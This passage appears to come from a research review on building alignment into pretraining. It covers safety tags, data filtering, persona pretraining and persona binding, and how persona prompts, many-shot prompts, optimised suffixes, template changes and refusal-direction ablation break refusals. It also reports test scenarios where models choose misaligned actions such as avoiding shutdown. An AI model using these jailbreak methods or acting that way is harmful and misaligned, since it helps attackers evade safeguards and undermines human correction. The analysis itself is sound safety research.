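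Maini and colleagues also compared teaching the tag in pretraining with teaching it only in instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, models that had learned the tag in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models that had learned it only in instruction tuning. This is close to a direct comparison of early and late training, but the pretraining data contained far more tagged text than the tuning data, so the amount of training differed as well as the timing. The experiment also tested whether the tag's effect survived further training, not whether it survived a contrary prompt.

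The models all had near-zero rates before the mathematics training, but they must already have differed in some way, because their rates diverged after identical training. NLL measurements or increasingly long many-shot prompts might have revealed the difference.

To make their filtered models more robust, O'Brien and colleagues added documents about dangerous biology, rewritten to contain errors, to the midtraining data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and suspect the documents were too incoherent to instil false beliefs.

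### When the lessons begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same rewritten text, refusals and tags to test when to introduce them. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They gave one model the safety material from the start. They trained others on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training before adding the material, and trained a last one on only safe text throughout.

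Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, and those that began the safety lessons at 20% or 60% were the safest. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain this, because average scores on seven general tests differed by less than two percentage points. The experiment shows that safe-only pretraining is worse than adding lessons about harm, but it included no model trained on raw web text, so it can't establish on its own that safe-only pretraining is worse than using unfiltered text.

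With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the best results on plain harmful requests. This may be because SafeBeam depends on the model's ability to predict the tag, and an earlier start gives the model more training on it.

Sam and colleagues also attacked the models with optimised suffixes. Under SafeBeam, a decoding method that acts on what the model has learned about harm, the models were significantly more robust when the lessons started at 20% or 60% than when they started at once or never. Timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling, which is evidence against the idea that earlier lessons make refusals harder to override with a prompt in that setting. A many-shot prompt might give a different result, though, because it contains example replies and a suffix does not.

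The suffix results also complicate the argument from clearer concepts. Linear classifiers separated safe from harmful text best in the models that received the safety material from the beginning, especially with tags. But the models that received it later resisted the suffixes best under SafeBeam, so a clearer concept was not enough to make a model more resistant.

This experiment changed the timing and quantity of safety material together. Training included the material for 600 billion tokens when it was introduced at the start, 480 billion when it was introduced 20% of the way through, and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters beyond quantity because more safety material did not consistently make the models safer. But quantity alone could explain that result if too much safety material is as bad as too little. Separating the two effects would require training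 models on the same amount of safety text at different times.

### Removing discussion of AI

Tice and colleagues filtered out a different subject, using a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings and fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and they replaced the removed text by repeating some of what remained.

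The base models were tested on scenarios in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many possible goals. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the rates were 22% and 40%.

The filtered model seems to have a better disposition, but probably a weak one. The filter removed accounts of both well-behaved and dangerous AI systems, and Tice and colleagues say the model is likely ignorant of the considerations behind deceptive behaviour. Adding accounts of well-behaved AI systems lowered the misalignment rate much further than filtering did.

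Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. Perhaps the filtered model relied on what it had learned about decent behaviour in people, and the aligned options sounded more decent. This default would include few expectations about how AIs in particular behave, so a prompt that showed an AI behaving badly would have little to override.

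The filter improved the log-odds by 0.6 nats on the first set of questions and 0.9 on the second. If each contrary example contributed 0.1 nats, as in the hypothetical calculations for the two-character model, six to nine additional examples would cancel that improvement. Tice and colleagues did not test this, so the real number is unknown.

### Intercept, slope and floor

None of these experiments varied the number of harmful examples in the prompt, so none measured a slope. All of Tice and colleagues' results, and most of Maini and colleagues' and Sam and colleagues', come from prompts without example replies, so they bear mainly on the intercept. On that evidence, filtering out harmful text in general tends to lower the intercept for harmful replies, while rewritten text and refusals raise it.

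Only the biology experiments are relevant to the floor on NLL. If a correct answer depends on a fact that the model never learned, examples on other questions can teach it to attempt an answer but cannot supply the fact, so the NLL of the correct answer should level off at a high value. This protection disappears once the prompt contains the fact, and it does not stop the model from complying with a wrong answer.

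The few-shot results for the models from Maini and colleagues could reflect a difference in how often the models complied without examples or in how much each example raised compliance. Suppose that, with 16 examples, an unfiltered model complied with 20% of requests and a filtered one with 40%. If both had complied with 1% without examples, each example would have added 0.20 nats to the unfiltered model's log-odds of complying and 0.26 to the filtered model's. But if the filtered model had started at 2.6%, each example would have added 0.20 nats for both. On 250 requests, starting rates of 1% and 2.6% would mean two or three harmful replies versus six or seven, a difference too small to detect reliably.

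## Persona prompts against dispositions from pretraining

Researchers who test alignment in pretraining mostly tell the model to respond as an AI assistant, the character that aligned training text usually describes. A persona prompt tells the model to play a different character. Whether a pretrained disposition persists under such a prompt depends on whether it belongs to the model as a whole or only to one of the characters the model can play.

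### One model, many characters

Marks and colleagues propose a theory called the persona selection model, in which the Assistant is one of many characters and the language model resembles the actor or author behind them. They note that assistants often appear to express emotions, such as frustration with a hard task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. This is easier to explain if the Assistant inherited its traits from human characters in the pretraining text.

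If the theory is right, a persona prompt should change behaviour easily. After post-training, the model can still simulate the con artists and hostile machines in its pretraining text, so the prompt can select one of them without the model having to unlearn anything.

The theory leaves open what alignment in pretraining would change. Aligned text might improve every character the model can play, which would leave fewer bad ones for a persona prompt to select. Or it might shape only the assistant character, in which case a disposition could be very firm in the assistant and have no effect when the model plays someone else. The definition of the alignment prior that Tice and colleagues use allows for the second possibility, because the prior is always relative to a given character.

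When a user tells a fully trained assistant to play a burglar, the model may predict what a burglar would say, or it may predict what an assistant playing a burglar would say. The assistant playing a burglar could adopt the burglar's voice and still withhold working instructions for a break-in, because its own dispositions would still apply. A change of tone is therefore not enough to show that a persona prompt has overridden those dispositions.

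Persona prompts have worked against refusals for years. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah and colleagues used a language model to help write persona prompts that led several leading assistants of the time to answer harmful requests. Like other tests of finished assistants, this one cannot show which stage of training produced the refusals that the prompts overcame.

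### Dispositions attached to a name

Tice and colleagues tried to give a good disposition to a character other than the AI assistant. They midtrained a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous being named with a special token, a marker rather than an ordinary word. The being followed a list of principles and was often not the main character. When the model played this being in the team's usual scenarios, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. The researchers take this as some evidence that an alignment prior can develop for other characters.

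The evidence is weak because the researchers added the stories to filtered data but compared the result with the unfiltered model. Filtering alone made misaligned choices rarer, so it may explain some or all of the improvement. The stories were also much less effective than the team's main method, documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. Those documents resembled the test scenarios more closely, so a fair comparison would need similar documents about the special-token character.

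Training on the aligned documents had little effect on general personality. Tice and colleagues told their base models that they were AI systems, then gave them about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on eight traits. The training lowered scores for two dark traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the models barely differed on the five traits that psychologists use to describe ordinary personality, such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of the remaining differences. The results for the dark traits are also hard to interpret, because the lowest scores came from a model trained on filtered data plus documents about misbehaving AI systems. The team concludes that the aligned documents may have had a fairly narrow effect.

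The same team also tested its post-trained models with different system prompts, in effect testing very mild persona prompts. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices under three kinds of system prompt: one with no description of the model, one that called the model an AI assistant, and one that called it a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. All four models had the same post-training. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the change in log-odds from adding the three adjectives.

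| Pretraining data | No description | AI assistant | With three adjectives | Effect of the adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 | −0.32 |
| Filtered | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 | −0.18 |
| Unfiltered plus misaligned AIs | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 | −0.33 |
| Unfiltered plus aligned AIs | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 | −0.32 |

Calling the unfiltered model an AI assistant made it choose worse. On a second set of questions, for which the team had written no training documents, its rate of bad choices rose from 29.2% to 38.8%, while the model trained on aligned documents stayed at 9.6%. One would expect this if the words "AI assistant" trigger what a model learned about AI systems in pretraining. The third row fits this explanation less well, because a model trained on many extra accounts of misbehaving AIs should also have become worse when told it was an AI assistant.

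The adjectives lowered the log-odds by about the same amount in each model, with differences within the noise. This mild description therefore seems to shift the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever disposition the model learned in pretraining. But it described the same character more favorably, whereas a hostile persona prompt describes a different character. The mild description's effect also varied among public models that were trained differently, from 0.60 for Llama 2 7B to 0.03 for Olmo 3 7B.

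### A character present from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, is a more ambitious attempt to build a character in pretraining. From 500 billion tokens of text, the researchers selected every document that a classifier had flagged as harmful, plus an equal quantity of harmless text, which together made up about 10% of all documents. At a random point in each selected document, they inserted a first-person comment in which a character reflects on the text so far, guided by a written constitution of 35 articles. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and each followed a special marker for the assistant.

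The model learned to predict the original documents as well as the comments, so it still learned how harmful text continues. The researchers also kept the model from using the comment when it predicted the rest of each document, so that it learned the document's own voice as if the comment were absent. The method was therefore designed to add a character without changing the others, and the researchers describe that character as one persona among a multitude. This is close to the narrower view of what alignment in pretraining does.

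The experiment used five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. One received the comments throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third at both times. Two control models received no comments. One of these trained on the ordinary data, and the other trained without learning from the flagged documents. All five were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant replied as the new character and cited articles of the constitution.

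After fine-tuning, the model that had received comments from the start chose the constitutional option in 66.7% of test questions, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model and 25% expected from guessing. In moral dilemmas about AI behaviour that the training had not targeted, such as whether to admit to being an AI, the model with early comments chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with comments only in midtraining. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, whereas models without early comments favoured learning and creativity.

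The one exception was dilemmas about corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), on which the ordinary model did best. A model that holds its values more firmly might be less willing to let people change them, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Every model trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the two controls, but those that received the comments in midtraining did at least as well as the one that received them only throughout pretraining. Recent exposure therefore seems to have been enough for the model's refusals, even though early exposure seems to have mattered for its values. The researchers suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that a model learns in post-training.

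These comparisons control for the content of the comments, but not perfectly for timing. The midtraining-only model was trained on all of its comments in a final stage, as its learning rate fell to zero, whereas the other model was trained on them alongside ordinary text. Early comments also helped less in a 1.7-billion-parameter version trained on 100 billion tokens, improving choices in the dilemmas by only 2 points over the ordinary model. The researchers interpret the larger gain at 3 billion parameters as a sign that the benefit grows with the amount of pretraining, but two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

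Results from the smaller models are weak evidence about why the comments worked. When the researchers rewrote the comments in the third person or replaced them with summaries, the score on the constitution test stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Text about the constitution may therefore be less useful than text in which the character expresses its values as its own. But at this scale the ordinary model scored only 26% and the best one 37%, so the variants had little room to differ.

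### Binding the assistant to the character

A character learned in pretraining affects users only if the finished assistant is that character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* calls the post-training step that connects the two "persona binding". To study it, the researchers kept the users' prompts in the fine-tuning conversations but replaced the replies with the original ones from public datasets.

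With the original replies, the advantage on the moral dilemmas disappeared. The jailbreak success rate also rose, from 12% to 39% for the model that received comments in both pretraining and midtraining. The special marker for the assistant mattered much less than the content and style of the replies, so the assistant seems to take on the pretrained character mainly when fine-tuning makes it talk like that character.

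A second experiment tested whether the assistant could use knowledge of the character that fine-tuning had not taught it. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and then gave it prompts to which that article was relevant. Across five articles, the model with early comments cited the missing article at 21% of its normal rate. The ordinary model, which had never seen these articles, never cited them. The assistant had evidently learned something in pretraining that fine-tuning had not shown it, although citing an article doesn't show that the model would act on it.

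The researchers conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Fine-tuning on replies in the character's voice improved constitution following, the dilemmas and jailbreak resistance even in the ordinary model, whose earlier training did not include the character. Pretraining on the character made these improvements larger but was not necessary for them.

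Persona binding also suggests how a persona prompt could bypass a deep disposition. The model may have learned the character from 500 billion tokens, but it learned that the assistant is this character from only 300,000 conversations. A prompt that says "you are someone else" contradicts only what the model learned from those conversations. It could therefore work even if the character's values were as firm as the researchers hope, because the model would no longer be playing that character.

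### When refusals break and values remain

The researchers tested how stable the binding was by disturbing the finished models in two ways. One was to change the chat template, the fixed format that marks whose turn it is to speak. The other was to alter the weights so that the model could no longer represent the refusal direction, which they calculated as the average difference between the model's internal states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

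Both changes removed much of the refusal behaviour in all five models, and the models trained on comments lost the most. The damage was fairly specific, since general ability changed by at most three percentage points. The researchers suggest that models with stronger alignment may represent harm more cleanly, which makes that representation easier to cancel. The changes affected the models' values less. Scores on the constitution test and the dilemmas worsened, but the models trained on comments from the start still did better than the others.

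The paper's main text and appendix describe the template test differently. According to the main text, the researchers replaced the special marker with the plain word "assistant". According to the appendix, they replaced the whole template with a plain-text conversation in which an assistant answers five factual questions, on topics such as capital cities. If the appendix is right, the prompt also contained five examples of an assistant complying with harmless requests. Kim and colleagues found that harmless material could weaken refusals in long prompts, but they used far more text than five short exchanges. The unfamiliar format is probably a better explanation, though the test cannot separate the two.

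The template test changed the format of the request, and the other test changed the model's weights, but neither told the model to be a different character, as a persona prompt does. A value that survives both tests might still disappear when the user asks the model to play a character who doesn't hold it.

One of the paper's eight jailbreak benchmarks tests persona prompts. The researchers combined 16 widely shared role-play templates with 100 harmful requests to make 1,600 prompts. They sampled five replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. Even so, the average success rate across the five models was below 1%.

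A rate that low can hardly reveal differences between the models. It also doesn't show that pretraining protected them, because the average includes the two controls. All five models were fine-tuned on safety conversations, including some built on jailbreak attempts, so they may simply have recognised well-known templates. A 3-billion-parameter model may also play a complicated character too badly to produce a useful harmful answer, and the automatic judge would count that failed attempt as safe.

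In the same tests, when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original replies, attack success rates rose on all eight benchmarks for every model pretrained on comments, including the benchmark of role-play prompts. Since pretraining was the same, resistance to persona prompts depended at least partly on fine-tuning. The strongest attack, in which another language model repeatedly revised its prompt, succeeded 45% of the time on average. This attack, which used role-play as one of its three starting strategies, was the exception to the researchers' finding that the comments helped most against strong attacks.

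Further training weakened refusals as well. After the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early comments did not clearly protect against this rise, though the early-comment models still scored higher on values. Results for values and refusals thus diverged in three separate tests, so a model's firm values are not safe evidence that it will keep refusing under a persona prompt.

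### Drift and stability in finished assistants

An assistant can also leave its character without being told to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report that models drift into harmful or bizarre behaviour in response to emotionally charged messages and questions about their own nature. They found that a single direction in a model's internal states represents the Assistant persona. Depending on which way they pushed the states along this direction, they could stabilise helpful behaviour or cause the drift.

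This kind of drift falls between a persona prompt and a many-shot prompt. Each message makes the usual assistant a slightly less likely speaker, even though nobody names a new character or supplies examples of bad behaviour. Finding a single direction is consistent with the idea that context and steering both change the probability the model assigns to the Assistant being the speaker. It doesn't show whether alignment in pretraining would raise that probability or only improve the Assistant's conduct while the probability stays high.

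Some training makes models less responsive to personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. It tested public models on mathematics problems under 16 personas, including experts, people with different levels of education and people in various jobs. It measured stability by dividing a model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best. Qwen3 models, which were trained with this method or learned from models trained with it, were more stable than Llama 3 models, which were trained without it.

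The more stable model, Qwen3-32B, was worse at playing a persona. When both models were prompted to act as a kindergartener, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sounded more like one in 60% of the comparisons that were not ties, according to an automatic judge. The two models differ in size, data and much else, so the researchers also trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how these copies performed on MATH500, a harder set of problems, and on a test of staying in character. The gap in log-odds between the best and worst personas is calculated from their two accuracies.

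| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability | Gap in log-odds | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.81 | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| Verifiable rewards | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 3.06 |
| Verifiable rewards with varied personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.82 | 0.31 | 3.41 |

Ordinary training on verifiable rewards made the model only slightly more stable and slightly worse at staying in character. On easy programming tasks, it reduced stability from 0.74 to 0.72. Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect on both measures but also lowered accuracy. The controlled results are therefore much weaker than the contrast between public models, and they don't show that verifiable rewards in particular are the cause. Training with a different persona in each prompt improved both stability and staying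 in character, so there is no necessary trade-off between them.

The theory that Oh and colleagues offer for training with personas has an implication for refusals. In log-odds, their formula for the chance of a correct answer under persona p becomes

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + 1/β,

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. The added term is the same for every persona. Accuracies under different personas converge because they all approach 100%, while the gap between personas in log-odds stays the same. Stability measured this way can improve even if a persona prompt has as much influence on the model as before.

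The measurements only partly agree with the formula. Ordinary training on verifiable rewards left most of the gap, but training with varied personas more than halved it, which the formula doesn't predict. Both figures are averages over problems of different difficulty, so the comparison is rough. If training rewarded refusals in the way the formula describes, it would make refusing more likely under every character, but a persona prompt would still subtract the same amount. Training would protect the model by raising the intercept, and a strong enough persona could overcome that. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy and role-play, not refusals, so the prediction about refusals is an inference from their theory.

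### Descriptions and examples on one scale

The simplest way to compare the two kinds of prompt is to suppose that a persona description adds a fixed amount, s, to the log-odds of a harmful reply, while n examples add evidence E(n):

L(n) = L(0) + s + E(n).

In this equation, a persona shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. A description is also evidence about who is speaking, so the arithmetic is the same whether we treat it as evidence or as a change in the prior.

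The number of examples a persona description can replace depends on how many the prompt already contains. Judging by Claude 2.0's replies to deceptive requests, a persona with an effect of one nat would replace about five examples at the rate seen between 8 and 16 shots, but more than a hundred at the rate seen between 64 and 128. Persona prompts could therefore be most useful to an attacker when the prompt already contains so many examples that adding more has little effect, assuming the persona's effect doesn't shrink too.

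Several results are consistent with a fixed shift, though none comes from an experiment that combined a hostile persona with a growing number of examples in models that differ only in pretraining. In the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, the effects of steering and examples add up, although a written instruction may not work like a steering vector. Wolf and colleagues obtained a short delay with a system prompt favouring good behaviour. The results of Kim and colleagues fit less well, because the choice of instruction changed the early part of their curves far more than the end. A fixed shift should have mattered at the end too, unless prompt length or a limit on the success rate hid its effect.

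A persona prompt's shift may not stay fixed as examples are added, for two reasons. First, each example moves a persona description at the start of the prompt further from the final question, which may weaken its effect. A single refusal had much less effect at the start of a prompt than at the end. Second, a role-play instruction could change the meaning of the examples. If the prompt has already said that the assistant is acting, a bad reply may be weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The persona would then raise the log-odds at first but reduce how much each example adds.

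Comparing s between models with different pretraining would also show whether alignment affects only the assistant or every character the model can play. Suppose the odds of a harmful reply are one in a thousand for an ordinary model acting as an assistant, and one in a million for an aligned model in the same role. If alignment shaped only the assistant, a persona prompt that fully replaced the assistant would erase the benefit of alignment and bring both models to the same odds, say one in ten. The shift s would be 4.6 nats in the ordinary model and 11.5 in the aligned one. If alignment had improved every character equally, the same prompt would add 4.6 nats to both, and the aligned model's odds of a harmful reply would still be a thousand times lower.
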